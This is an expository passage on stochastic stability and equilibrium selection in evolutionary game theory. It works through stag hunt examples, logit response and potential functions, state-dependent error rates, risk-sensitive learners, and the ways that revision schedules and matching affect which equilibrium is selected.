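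Finding every tree is laborious in larger games. *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution* (Ellison, 2000) introduced a shortcut. The radius of an equilibrium is the smallest number of errors that takes the population out of its basin of attraction. The coradius is the number of errors needed to reach the equilibrium from the worst starting point. If the radius is larger than the coradius, that equilibrium is the only stochastically stable one. All-hare meets this condition, with a radius of 7 and a coradius of 4. None of the three standards meets it (C has a radius of 2 and a coradius of 4), so that game still requires comparing trees.

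Ellison also pointed out that change comes more easily in small steps. Suppose a population needs three errors to move from A to B, and three more to move from B to either A or C. The six errors between A and C need not happen all at once, because the population can rest at B after the first three. The modified coradius therefore subtracts the radius of each resting point on the way. Here B has a radius of 3, so the total falls from 6 to 3. An equilibrium that fails the first test may pass with this smaller number.

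### Logit response and the potential function

Error counting treats all errors as equally likely, but logit response does not. When players in a potential game revise one at a time using logit response, a formula gives the whole long-run distribution. Blume first studied this process in 1993 for players on a grid, and *How Noise Matters* (Blume, 1994) applied it to populations whose members meet at random.

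Suppose each of $N$ players is equally likely to revise next. Let $s$ and $s'$ be two strategy profiles that differ only in what player $i$ does. To get from one to the other, player $i$ must receive the revision and then choose the right strategy:

$$P(s \to s') = \frac{1}{N}\,\frac{e^{\beta \pi_i(s')}}{Z_i}, \qquad P(s' \to s) = \frac{1}{N}\,\frac{e^{\beta \pi_i(s)}}{Z_i}.$$

$Z_i$ adds up the exponentials for all of player $i$'s strategies. It depends only on what the others are doing, and they stay put, so it is the same in both expressions. Dividing one by the other gives

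$$\frac{P(s \to s')}{P(s' \to s)} = e^{\beta[\pi_i(s') - \pi_i(s)]} = e^{\beta[\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)]},$$

where the last step is the definition of a potential. Now give each profile a weight $\mu(s)$ proportional to $e^{\beta\Phi(s)}$. Then

$$\mu(s)\,P(s \to s') = \mu(s')\,P(s' \to s).$$

This condition is called detailed balance. Equal probability flows in each direction between any two profiles, so the weights don't change over time. Play can reach any profile from any other, so this is the only stationary distribution. As $\beta$ grows, the weight concentrates on the global maximum of $\Phi$.

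If players revise at different fixed rates, the rates cancel just as $1/N$ does. But the argument works only if players revise one at a time. When two players switch together, each changes the other's $Z$, so the denominators no longer match.

Let each of the eleven hunters receive the average payoff from playing the other ten. The potential is then the two-player potential summed over all 55 pairs and divided by ten. It is 11 at all-hare, 5.5 at all-stag and lowest, at 3.3, with seven stag hunters. At $\beta = 3$, all-hare is $e^{16.5}$, or about 15 million, times as likely as all-stag, and all eleven hunt hare about 97 percent of the time. The potential must fall by 2.2 for the population to leave all-stag and by 7.7 for it to leave all-hare. This gap is wider than the gap in the number of errors needed, 4 to leave all-stag and 7 to leave all-hare, because the errors that lead away from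 hare also reduce the hunter's payoff more. The first error away from all-hare reduces it by 2, while the first away from all-stag reduces it by 1.

The two kinds of error can also select different equilibria. Sandholm gives a stag hunt in which hare always pays 2 and stag pays $7x^2$, where $x$ is the share of stag hunters. Stag is better once $x$ exceeds about 0.53, so hare has the slightly larger basin. In the long-run distribution Sandholm computed for 100 agents, at least 88 hunted hare nearly all the time when revisers erred 5 percent of the time regardless of cost. Under logit response with $\beta = 4$, all 100 hunted stag nearly all the time. An error costs at most 2 in hare's basin but up to 5 in stag's, and under logit response this difference in cost outweighs the difference in basin size.

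### Error rates that vary from state to state

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, questioned the assumption that agents err equally often in every state. If errors are experiments, people who earn the game's highest payoff have little reason to experiment, while people stuck at a worse equilibrium might well try something else.

Suppose the eleven hunters err 1 percent of the time when hare is the best response, but 0.01 percent of the time when stag is. Leaving all-stag still takes four errors and leaving all-hare seven. But the odds are now $9999^4/99^7$, or about 107 to 1, in favor of all-stag, because four of the rare errors are less likely than seven of the common ones.

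More generally, if the error rate is $\varepsilon$ in hare's basin and $\varepsilon^\alpha$ in stag's, the chance of leaving all-stag is of order $\varepsilon^{4\alpha}$ and the chance of leaving all-hare is of order $\varepsilon^7$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, all-stag is selected whenever $\alpha$ is above 7/4. In Bergin and Lipman's own example, another stag hunt, the better-paying equilibrium has about 40 percent of the states in its basin, and the critical value of $\alpha$ approaches 3/2 in large populations.

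Their theorem extends the example to any finite process and nearly any way of adding errors to it. Every long-run distribution that is possible without errors (all-stag, all-hare, or any mixture of the two) is also the limit for some choice of vanishing error rates. Rare errors therefore narrow down the equilibria only when combined with an assumption about how error rates compare across states.

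The theorem applies only if the error rates in the two basins approach zero at different speeds. If one rate is always a fixed multiple of the other, the error counts determine the outcome in the limit, and all-hare is selected again. But the limit can be a poor guide to a real population. With error rates of 1 percent in one basin and 0.01 percent in the other, the odds favor all-stag by 107 to 1. If both rates are ten times smaller, their ratio is unchanged, but the odds favor all-hare by about 10 to 1. When the error rates can be estimated, it's better to compute the odds from them than to rely on the limit.

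### Restricting the noise

Bergin and Lipman wanted a model of why errors happen, to replace the bare assumption that they occur at a constant rate. They didn't argue that every pattern of errors is plausible.

Blume asked which properties of the noise matter for selection. Let $\Delta$ be the payoff advantage of stag over hare at the current state, and suppose the log odds of choosing stag are $\beta g(\Delta)$, where $g$ never decreases and $g(0) = 0$. Logit response has $g(\Delta) = \Delta$. If errors are equally likely, $g$ depends only on which strategy has the higher payoff. Blume calls the noise skew-symmetric if $g(-\Delta) = -g(\Delta)$, which means that a given advantage shifts the log odds by the same amount whichever strategy has it. When members of a large population are matched at random to play a symmetric two-strategy coordination game, all skew-symmetric noise selects the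 risk-dominant equilibrium. This holds even if the noise differs between agents, provided that each agent's is skew-symmetric.

Conversely, for any $g$ without this symmetry, there is a coordination game in which the risk-dominated equilibrium is selected. Asymmetric noise is plausible. In one of Blume's examples, agents see one strategy's payoff exactly and the other's with a skewed error that averages zero, which is enough to select the risk-dominated equilibrium.

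Symmetry is not sufficient when payoffs are nonlinear, as the $7x^2$ example shows. *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability* (Sandholm, 2010) gives the exact condition for noisy best-response rules under which a larger loss never makes an error more likely. All these rules select stag if, for every $a \geq 0$, stag is ahead in payoff by at least $a$ in more states than hare is. They all select hare if the reverse holds for every $a$. Otherwise the selection depends on the rule. In the $7x^2$ game, hare is ahead in more states, but only stag is ever ahead by more than 2, so neither strategy meets the condition. With random matching, the condition reduces to risk dominance.

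None of this explains where errors come from. An explanation appears in the work of van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, whose agents have unsteady hands and can steady them with effort. Reducing the chance $\varepsilon$ of a slip costs $\delta v(\varepsilon)$, which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. An agent reduces $\varepsilon$ until a further reduction would cost more than it saves. With $v(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon - \ln \varepsilon$, and a loss of $\ell$ from each slip, the agent settles on

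$$\varepsilon = \frac{\delta}{\delta + \ell}.$$

At $\delta = 0.01$, a hunter who would lose 1 by slipping does so about 1 percent of the time, and one who would lose 2 slips about 0.5 percent of the time. As $\delta$ goes to zero, both rates go to zero, but the first stays about twice the second. Because this ratio stays fixed, the number of errors needed to leave each equilibrium still determines which one is selected. For symmetric two-strategy games, van Damme and Weibull's result doesn't depend on this particular $v$. A player always loses more by slipping away from the risk-dominant equilibrium than from the other one, so these slips are rarer, and the larger basin means more of them are needed to leave.

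Asymmetric games need more care. Suppose two players coordinate on an equilibrium that pays them 5 and 1 or on one that pays 2 and 2, and get nothing if they fail to coordinate. The first is risk-dominant, by the general definition that multiplies the two players' losses (5 × 1 against 2 × 2). But the second player loses only 1 by slipping there, and every other slip from an equilibrium costs at least 2. Van Damme and Weibull construct an effort cost for which slips that lose 1 become vastly more common than slips that lose 2, at least along one sequence of shrinking $\delta$. Along that sequence the population ends up at the second equilibrium. They rule such cases out with regularity conditions on $v$. (A related paper, *Control costs and potential for spatial games* (2002), derives logit-like rules from the same idea of costly control.)

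*Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that the result depends mainly on the assumption that players consider payoff losses when they choose their error rates, and that the effort cost contributes little. This assumption seems to be the real disagreement with Bergin and Lipman. In the stag hunt, an error loses a player less at all-stag than at all-hare (1 against 2), but everyone earns more at all-stag (4 against 2). If agents are more careful when they have more to lose, all-hare becomes harder to leave. If they experiment more when they earn little, all-hare becomes easier to leave, possibly by enough to reverse the selection. Which of these describes a given population is an empirical question, to be answered by measuring the error rates at the two equilibria.

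### Risk-sensitive learners

The selected equilibrium can also change with equal error rates everywhere, if the agents care about risk. In Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, one randomly chosen agent revises at each step, and it values an uncertain payoff $R$ at

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\gamma R}\right]$$

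instead of at its average. A positive $\gamma$ means that the agent likes risk, a negative one that it dislikes risk, and as $\gamma$ approaches zero the formula gives the ordinary average. At $\gamma = 0.5$, an even chance of 4 or nothing is worth 2.87 to the agent instead of 2.

This changes the best response itself, and with it the sizes of the basins. In the notation used earlier for the stag hunt's payoffs, stag becomes the best response when the share of stag hunters exceeds

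$$x^*_\gamma = \frac{e^{\gamma d} - e^{\gamma b}}{(e^{\gamma a} - e^{\gamma c}) + (e^{\gamma d} - e^{\gamma b})}.$$

For payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2, the threshold is 0.67 for risk-neutral hunters, 0.88 at $\gamma = -0.5$ and 0.37 at $\gamma = 0.5$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the error counts for the eleven hunters swap, so leaving all-hare now takes 4 errors and leaving all-stag takes 7. With a 1 percent error rate, the odds are therefore 970,299 to 1 in favor of all-stag.

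Mohammadi and colleagues prove that a game like this one, where one equilibrium has the higher payoff and the other has the better worst case, has a single cutoff for $\gamma$. A large enough population ends up at the higher-payoff equilibrium if $\gamma$ is above the cutoff and at the safer one if $\gamma$ is below it. The cutoff depends on the kind of error. For the stag hunt here, it is about 0.28 if all errors are equally likely and 0.42 under logit response. A population with $\gamma = 0.35$ would therefore go to stag if all errors are equally likely and to hare under logit response. The population needed for the result to hold may grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches the cutoff.

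Sometimes one equilibrium meets both goals. Suppose stag yields 4 against stag and 1 against hare, while hare yields 0 against stag and 2 against hare. Stag then has both the higher payoff at equilibrium and the better worst case. Mohammadi and colleagues show that in such games a large population selects that equilibrium whatever its attitude to risk, under either kind of error. The same holds when two populations with different attitudes play each other. When the goals favor different equilibria, the two-population problem under logit response is still open.

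## Testing the selected equilibrium against a different update schedule

The formula that weights each profile by $e^{\beta\Phi}$ holds only if agents revise one at a time. A forecaster often can't be sure that agents do, and so should repeat the selection for schedules that let several agents revise together. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer published a method for this in 2010 that works for any revision process.

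### Waste and revision trees

The method counts lost payoff instead of errors. Suppose the agents in a set $J$ revise together and take the population from profile $s$ to profile $s'$. Each of them chose its new strategy while the others were still playing $s$. The waste of the transition is the payoff they gave up by that standard:

$$W(s \to s', J) = \sum_{j \in J}\left[\max_{a}\,\pi_j(a, s_{-j}) - \pi_j(s'_j, s_{-j})\right],$$

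where $s_{-j}$ stands for what everyone except $j$ does at $s$. A reviser who picks a best response wastes nothing. A reviser who keeps its old strategy when another would pay more does waste something, although nothing visible happens. If different sets of revisers could produce the same transition, the smallest waste counts.

Under logit response with large $\beta$, an agent picks a strategy whose payoff is $d$ below the best available with probability of order $e^{-\beta d}$. Revising agents choose independently, so their probabilities multiply, and the whole transition has probability of order $e^{-\beta W}$, where $W$ is the sum of their payoff losses.

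Revision trees work like the trees used to count errors, except that they include all profiles, not only those where play can settle, and use only transitions the revision process allows. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer proved that a profile is stochastically stable exactly when one of its revision trees has the minimum total waste among all revision trees.

For two hunters playing the stag hunt, the cheapest trees have these totals:

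| Revision process | Into both hare | Into both stag | Into either mismatched profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Independent | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Simultaneous | 2 | 4 | 3 |

In the first two rows, a mismatched pair can reach either equilibrium with no waste, so waste comes only from leaving both-stag (1) or both-hare (2). The differences between the totals match the differences in the potential (2, 1 and 0), as they should.

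When the hunters always revise together, a mismatched pair swaps strategies without waste, but it can't stop swapping without some waste. To reach both-hare, the hunter on hare has to stay on hare even though its partner was hunting stag, which wastes 1. To reach both-stag, the other hunter has to stay on stag against hare, which wastes 2. Both-hare still has the tree with the least waste, so it is still selected, but mismatched play now ranks second, ahead of both-stag.

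### How often the hunters are mismatched

For two players, the long-run shares under simultaneous revision are easy to find. The hunters' current strategies always belong to different ones of the two separate chains that simultaneous revision creates, so once the starting point is forgotten, they are independent of each other. Let $s$ be the long-run probability that a hunter hunts stag. At $\beta = 2$, a hunter picks stag with probability $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.881$ if the partner hunts stag and $1/(1+e^{4}) = 0.018$ if the partner hunts hare. In the long run $s$ must reproduce itself, so

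$$s = 0.881\,s + 0.018\,(1-s),$$

which gives $s = 0.131$. Both hunt stag with probability $s^2$, and they are mismatched with probability $2s(1-s)$. One at a time, the weights are $e^4$ for both-hare, $e^2$ for both-stag and 1 for each mismatched profile.

| Share of time at $\beta = 2$ | One at a time | Simultaneous |
|---|---|---|
| Both hare | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| Both stag | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Mismatched | 3.1% | 22.8% |

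The average number of stag hunters is 0.26 in both columns. Auletta and colleagues prove that the averages must match in any two-player potential game, because a profile's long-run probability under simultaneous logit response is the product of the probabilities that each player's strategy has under one-at-a-time revision. The same holds on a network that splits into two groups with links only between them, such as a square grid, if each group is treated as one player. On such a network, you can't distinguish the two schedules by the average share of stag hunters alone, even though mismatches between the two players here are seven times as common under simultaneous revision.

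If neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, each player uses each strategy half the time by symmetry, and under simultaneous revision the players spend a quarter of their time at each of the four profiles. This is true at every $\beta$, so even with vanishing noise the players fail to coordinate half the time.

### A stable profile that is not an equilibrium

In the stag hunt, the selected profile is at least an equilibrium under all three schedules, but it may not be in games where agents are indifferent between strategies. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and each gets 0 if both choose B and 1 otherwise. (B, B) is the only profile that isn't an equilibrium, since either player would gain by switching to A.

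The potential is 1 at three profiles and 0 at (B, B). One at a time, the share of time at (B, B) is therefore

$$\frac{1}{3e^{\beta}+1},$$

which is 0.6 percent at $\beta = 4$ and goes to zero as $\beta$ grows.

Under simultaneous revision, let $b$ be the long-run probability that a player chooses B. Against A both strategies pay 1, so the player tosses a coin. Against B it chooses B only by mistake, with probability $1/(1+e^\beta)$. Hence

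$$b = \frac{1-b}{2} + \frac{b}{1+e^{\beta}}.$$

At $\beta = 4$ this gives $b = 0.337$, and both players choose B with probability $b^2$, or 11.4 percent of the time. As $\beta$ grows, $b$ approaches 1/3 and the share of (B, B) approaches 1/9. The players can reach (B, B) without making a mistake, because both are indifferent at (A, A) and both choose B one time in four. This transition has zero waste, so (B, B) is stochastically stable.

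(B, B) is also stochastically stable under independent revision, but this means only that its limiting share is above zero, and the share can be very small. If each player revises with probability $r$ at each moment, the share is $r/(24-15r)$, which is 3 percent for $r = 0.5$, 0.4 percent for $r = 0.1$ and 0.04 percent for $r = 0.01$.

Penna shows that indifference can enlarge the set of stable profiles under independent revision. If 99 drivers instead of 100 choose between the two roads, the best possible split is 50/49. A driver on the busier road is then indifferent to switching, because they would still be one of 50. All 50 could switch at once without waste, which would put everyone on one road. From there, any group of drivers can move to the empty road, again without waste. Every profile is therefore stochastically stable, including the two with all 99 drivers on the same road. With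 100 drivers, the 50/50 splits are strict equilibria, and only they are stable.

A planner has little reason to worry about the 99th driver. If each driver revises with probability 0.01, the chance that all fifty indifferent drivers switch at a given moment is about 1 in $10^{115}$. Penna acknowledges that the stable set can be too pessimistic when revision is this rare, because the process is then close to one in which drivers revise one at a time.

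### Strict equilibria under any regular process

A revision process is regular if every agent has a positive chance of revising alone. One-at-a-time and independent revision are regular, but simultaneous revision is not. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2016) prove in *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria* that under any regular process, logit response selects only strict equilibria in weakly acyclic games. The theorem requires that a path of best responses lead from each profile to a strict equilibrium.

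The proof shows that a profile $s$ can't be stable if it isn't a strict equilibrium, because any tree into $s$ can be changed into a tree with less total waste that leads into a strict equilibrium. The change adds the arrows along a path of best responses from $s$ to a strict equilibrium and removes the old arrows out of the profiles on that path. Regularity guarantees that the process allows the new arrows, and they have no waste. One of the removed arrows led out of the strict equilibrium, and such arrows always have positive waste, so the total falls.

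Their 2010 paper claimed convergence to equilibrium for a class of games that includes every potential game, with or without ties. Coucheney, Durand, Gaujal and Touati (2014) used the (B, B) game to show that an assumption was missing, and repaired the result by assuming that best responses are unique. For potential games, the 2016 theorem requires only the weaker condition that all pure equilibria are strict.

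A forecaster can use the theorem to rule out outcomes like (B, B) whenever the game passes this test and agents sometimes revise their strategies alone, but not to predict which strict equilibrium the population will reach.

### When joint revision changes the selection

Alós-Ferrer and Netzer call the selection of the potential maximiser a knife-edge result. It can fail when players revise one at a time if the game has only a weighted potential, which records each player's gains on that player's own scale. In one example, two players can coordinate on payoffs of (5, 1) or (2, 2). The (5, 1) equilibrium has the higher weighted potential, but logit response selects (2, 2) because the second player loses only 1 by leaving (5, 1), while either player loses 2 by leaving (2, 2).

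It can also fail in an exact potential game if agents may revise together. A game with three agents is enough to show this. Each agent decides whether to act, and all three receive the same payoff:

| Number who act | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each | 9 | 10 | 5 | 8 |

The agents share a common payoff, which serves as the game's potential. The game has four pure equilibria, all strict. A single agent acts in three of them, and all three agents act in the fourth. When agents update one at a time, logit response selects the single-actor equilibria, which have the highest potential. Moving from one of these to the equilibrium where all three act requires a second agent to join by mistake, which wastes 5 units of payoff. Moving back requires one agent to stop by mistake, which wastes 3.

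Independent revision allows a less wasteful route from a single-actor profile to the equilibrium where all three act. The single actor stops by mistake, which wastes only 1. Now nobody acts, and each of the three can raise their payoff from 9 to 10 by acting. If they all revise at that moment, all three start to act, with no further waste. Leaving the all-three equilibrium still wastes 3. The least wasteful tree into all-three now wastes 3 in total (1 for each of the single-actor profiles), while the least wasteful tree into a single-actor profile wastes 5, so the selection moves from the single-actor profiles to all-three.

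The long-run shares at $\beta = 2$ show the change building up as joint revision becomes more common:

| Revision process | One agent acts | All three act |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 95.1% | 0.6% |
| Independent, probability 0.01 | 89.0% | 6.9% |
| Independent, probability 0.1 | 55.7% | 41.2% |
| Simultaneous | 8.1% | 89.9% |

With a revision probability of 0.01, more than one agent revises in only one in a hundred of the moments when anyone revises. At $\beta = 2$ the forecast based on one-at-a-time revision is still mostly right. At $\beta = 4$ it is badly wrong, since it predicts that all three agents act 0.01 percent of the time and they actually do so 83 percent of the time. Joint revisions are equally rare at both values of $\beta$, but mistakes are much rarer at $\beta = 4$, so joint revisions have more influence on the outcome.

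Penna found a more harmful reversal in a model of computing jobs whose owners each want the least loaded machine. Suppose there are three machines, two jobs of size 29, one of size 30 and thirty of size 1. A balanced allocation gives loads of 39, 39 and 40. In a bad equilibrium, the two jobs of size 29 share one machine, the job of size 30 has another and the small jobs have the third, for loads of 58, 30 and 30. One-at-a-time logit response selects the balanced allocations, but independent revision selects the bad ones. In a balanced allocation, a small job on the fullest machine can move without facing a higher load. If all the small jobs there move together, they start a chain of joint moves that can end in any allocation, and no job in the chain expects a higher load at the time it moves. Any move out of the bad allocation requires at least one job to choose a machine where it expects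 a load at least 1 higher than if it stayed.

### Games in which the choice of schedule doesn't matter

In the stag hunt with eleven hunters, the selected equilibrium stays the same when all eleven revise at every moment, again assuming that all errors are equally likely.

From all-stag, three simultaneous errors leave eight stag hunters. Everyone still sees at least seven others hunting stag, which is enough to make stag the best response, so the population returns to all-stag. Four errors leave seven stag hunters. Each of them sees only six others hunting stag and switches to hare, while the four hare hunters see seven and switch to stag. Only four players now hunt stag, so at the next revision everyone hunts hare. Leaving all-stag therefore takes four errors, as it did before.

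Leaving all-hare now takes 8 errors, because after 7 the population goes through the same swap and returns to all-hare. The comparison is 4 errors against 8 instead of 4 against 7, so all-hare is still selected. At an error rate of 1 percent, the odds in its favour rise from about a million to one to about 190 million to one.

In *Robust stochastic stability*, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2012) call a profile robustly stochastically stable if it stays stable regardless of how revision opportunities arise and how agents break ties. For logit response, they prove that the potential maximiser is robust in symmetric two-strategy games that are supermodular, meaning that a strategy's advantage grows as more others use it. If all errors are equally likely, a weaker condition called strategic complementarity is enough. It requires, roughly, that additional stag hunters never turn the best response from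 stag to hare.

The reason is easiest to see under independent revision. In a supermodular game, each error reduces the loss from the next error in the same direction. The first hunter to leave all-hare by mistake loses 2, the second 1.7 and the seventh only 0.2, for a total of 7.7. If all seven err at the same moment, each loses 2 and the total is 14. Joint revision therefore adds no way out with a smaller total loss than the one already available. The game with three agents isn't supermodular. An agent who acts gains 1 if nobody else acts, loses 5 if one other does and gains 3 if two others do, which lets the agents overshoot from one equilibrium into another.

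Robustness also extends to some games with more than two strategies. In one of Penna's examples, players who start at the same place choose among several links to a common destination and split the cost of each link equally among its users. It can be an equilibrium for all of them to use a link that costs many times more than the cheapest one. Yet if one link is strictly cheaper than the rest, independent logit response selects it. This guarantee no longer holds when players start from different places. Penna gives a two-player network in which ties again make a non-equilibrium profile stable, with a cost of 5 when the best possible is 3.

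### Restoring the potential maximiser

Engineers who program a group of robots or sensors can choose the update rule, and they usually want the potential maximiser. The logit rule appeals to them because, according to *Finite-time convergence to an ϵ-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024), it is the only known learning rule that converges to this equilibrium, while others converge to an arbitrary one. But machines in the field can't always update one at a time. In *Revisiting log-linear learning*, Marden and Shamma (2012) designed variants that still select only potential maximisers when updates are synchronous, when the available actions change over time or when players have limited information.

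Synchronous updates need some restriction, since the three-agent example above shows that independent revision with a fixed probability can select the wrong equilibrium. In that game, when the revision probability $r$ is small and $\beta$ is large, the time with all three agents acting is about $re^{2\beta}/6$ times the time with one acting. If the designer makes $r$ shrink faster than $e^{-2\beta}$ as $\beta$ grows, this ratio goes to zero and the agents again select the potential maximiser. However, learning is slow because the agents revise so rarely.

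Restricted actions can reverse the selection even when agents revise one at a time. Suppose that two agents share a payoff, and that the column agent can move only one place left or right at each revision:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Down | 6 | −6 | −6 |

Moving from (Down, Left) to (Up, Right) wastes 6, when the row agent moves up by mistake. Moving back wastes 10. The column agent wastes 5 by moving from Right to Middle, and another 5 by moving on to Left while Right is still reachable and has a payoff of 5. Because leaving (Up, Right) wastes more, ordinary logit response among the reachable actions selects it, even though it is the equilibrium with the lower payoff.

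Marden and Shamma's remedy is binary log-linear learning, which *From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also describes. The revising agent draws one reachable alternative at random and makes a logit choice between that and its current action. An agent at Middle that draws Left has a payoff of 0 either way, so it loses nothing by moving. The way back now wastes only 5, and the agents select (Down, Left). *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning* (2023) extends these rules to games whose state changes as the agents play. It combines both the one-at-a-time and the independent version with Q-learning, for teams that share a common goal.

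## Comparing the speeds of play, revision and selection

A forecast based on the right update schedule can still be wrong because it leaves out speed. An agent that revises its strategy after only a few games may be responding to luck. A population may not last long enough to reach the equilibrium that rare errors select.

### Games per revision

Kandori, Mailath and Rob's agents compare average payoffs against the whole population, which suits agents that play many games between revisions. In *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching*, Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996) studied agents that each play only one randomly drawn opponent before the comparison. These agents also adopt whichever strategy earned more on average, but as errors become rare, the population selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium instead of the risk-dominant one.

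Suppose 100 hunters all hunt hare, and two of them switch to stag by mistake. They meet each other with probability 1/99. If they do, they earn 4 each while every hare hunter earns 2, so stag has the higher average payoff and everyone who revises switches to it. If they don't meet, they earn nothing and go back to hare. When all 100 revise together, two errors and one meeting are enough to move the whole population to stag.

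Luck helps hare much less. A hare hunter earns at most 3, and stag hunters who meet each other still earn 4. If $k$ hare hunters each meet a stag hunter, the average payoff from stag is

$$\frac{4(100-2k)}{100-k},$$

which falls below 3 only when $k$ is more than 20.

| Errors needed with 100 hunters | One game each | Average over all opponents |
|---|---|---|
| To leave all-hare | 2 | 68 |
| To leave all-stag | 21 | 33 |

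With a 1 percent error rate and simultaneous revision after every game, the population leaves all-hare after about 270 rounds on average and all-stag after about $10^{22}$. If the hunters instead compared their average payoffs over all opponents, leaving all-hare would take about $10^{110}$ rounds.

Very small groups are an exception. Among four hunters, a single hare hunter earns 3 while the three stag hunters average 8/3, so one error is enough to leave all-stag. Miękisz's *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* gives a formula for the group size below which one error is enough, and for these payoffs that size is five. With six or eight hunters, leaving either all-stag or all-hare takes two errors, and from ten hunters upwards all-stag is harder to leave than all-hare.

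Kamiński, Miękisz and Zaborowski (2018), in *Stochastic stability in three-player games*, found a similar effect of population size when hunters meet in groups of three. All three must hunt stag to catch one, which is worth 2 to each, while a hunter who chooses hare gets 1. In a population of three, it takes three errors to leave all-hare and one to leave all-stag. In a population of 30, three errors are still enough to leave all-hare if the three stag hunters land in the same group, but it takes seven to leave all-stag.

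### Luck under one-at-a-time revision

A lucky meeting has such a large effect on the 100 hunters because they all respond to it at the same time. If only one hunter revises after each round, the meeting adds one stag hunter, and adding another takes more luck. Miękisz proves that when agents revise one at a time, at any small fixed error rate, a large enough population spends nearly all its time with few agents playing the payoff-dominant strategy.

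By a rough calculation for 100 hunters with a 1 percent error rate, all-hare is more than $10^{40}$ times as likely as all-stag when hunters revise one at a time, but all-stag is more than $10^{19}$ times as likely as all-hare when they revise simultaneously. The payoffs, the error rate and the number of games that count are the same in both cases.

Robson and Vega-Redondo's result still holds under one-at-a-time revision in the limit as the error rate approaches zero. Leaving all-hare takes two errors and a long run of luck, while leaving all-stag takes 21 errors. As errors become rarer, 21 errors eventually become less likely than two errors and the run of luck. For 100 hunters, this happens at an error rate of around one in a million. Miękisz extends the large-population result to independent revision if each agent's revision probability is below $\varepsilon/n^3$, where $\varepsilon$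 is the error rate and $n$ the number of agents. For 100 hunters with an error rate of 1%, that bound is 1 in 100 million, though the proof doesn't show that the result fails at larger probabilities.

Playing more games before each revision also reduces the role of luck. If the hunters average their payoffs over ten rounds, two stag hunters have to meet in at least six of the ten to come out ahead, which has a chance of about 2 in 10 billion. But with the number of rounds fixed, vanishing errors again favor the payoff-dominant equilibrium, because the luck keeps a fixed probability, however small. A forecaster therefore needs the actual number of games, the population size and the error rate. (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016), in *Random matching in adaptive dynamics*, study how much a very small amount of matching luck can matter in the long run.)

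### When few games favor hare

Fewer games per revision can also help the other strategy. In *Evolutionary game theory*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) let $s$ randomly chosen pairs play, one pair after another. One individual, chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, then reproduces, and its copy replaces a random member of the population. Payoffs go back to zero and the cycle repeats.

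In their stag hunt, two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0.2 each, and in a mixed pair the defector gets 0.8 and the cooperator 0.01. When $s$ is large, cooperation takes over from any starting share above 0.49. As $s$ falls, this boundary moves towards 1, and at $s = 1$ almost any starting share leads to everyone defecting. It took about 100 games per reproduction to recover the 0.49 boundary.

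At $s = 1$, only the two individuals who have just played can reproduce. If they use the same strategy, that strategy is copied however little it earned. Payoffs matter only in mixed pairs, where the defector reproduces 99 percent of the time. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2, a stag hunter in a mixed pair earns nothing and never reproduces. A population of 100 that starts with 90 stag hunters then has about 1 chance in 1,500 of ending with all stag hunters, although 90 percent is far above the usual boundary of 2/3.

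Fast selection can even drive out a strategy that earns a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Roca and colleagues tried a game in which cooperators get 1 against a cooperator and 0.25 against a defector, while defectors get 0.75 and 0.01 respectively. At $s = 1$ defection took over from almost any start, since a defector gets more than the cooperator it meets. About ten games per reproduction were enough to restore cooperation. Giving everyone a baseline payoff, so that individuals who hadn't played could also reproduce, didn't change the direction of the effect.

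The two models give different results because their agents compare different payoffs. Robson and Vega-Redondo's agents compare the average payoffs of the two strategies, so two stag hunters who meet can give stag a higher average than the whole hare population earns. In the model of Roca and colleagues at $s = 1$, two stag hunters who meet gain no advantage over two hare hunters who meet. When agents play few games between revisions, a forecaster must know whose payoffs they compare to predict which equilibrium is favored.

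### Waiting for rare errors

Now suppose agents do respond to average payoffs, so rare errors select hare, and the population starts at all-stag. A group of eleven hunters who revise one at a time needs four errors to leave all-stag. Most errors disappear before the next one arrives, because a hunter who errs switches back at their next revision unless they err again.

With a 1 percent error rate, the group needs about 1.4 million revisions on average before all eleven hunt hare, or about 132,000 revisions per hunter. If each hunter revises once a day, that is about 360 years. With a 5 percent error rate, the average wait is about 330 days.

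The wait grows exponentially with the size of the group, because a larger group needs more errors at about the same time. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, gives its order of magnitude when everyone meets everyone as

$$\varepsilon^{-(N-1)q^*},$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and $q^*$ is the share of others who must use the risk-dominant strategy before it becomes the best response. For hare, $q^*$ is 1/3. With 101 hunters and a 1 percent error rate, the wait is about $10^{40}$ revisions per hunter, so no real group of this size will get from stag to hare this way. Kandori, Mailath and Rob's own example was the QWERTY keyboard, which has too many users for independent individual switches to replace it in any reasonable time.

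### Neighbors on a ring

The wait is much shorter if agents respond only to a few neighbors. In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) found that history largely determines play in a large population where everyone meets everyone, but that evolutionary forces may determine it when agents interact with small sets of neighbors. In one of Ellison's models, the agents are on a ring and each plays the $k$ nearest agents on either side.

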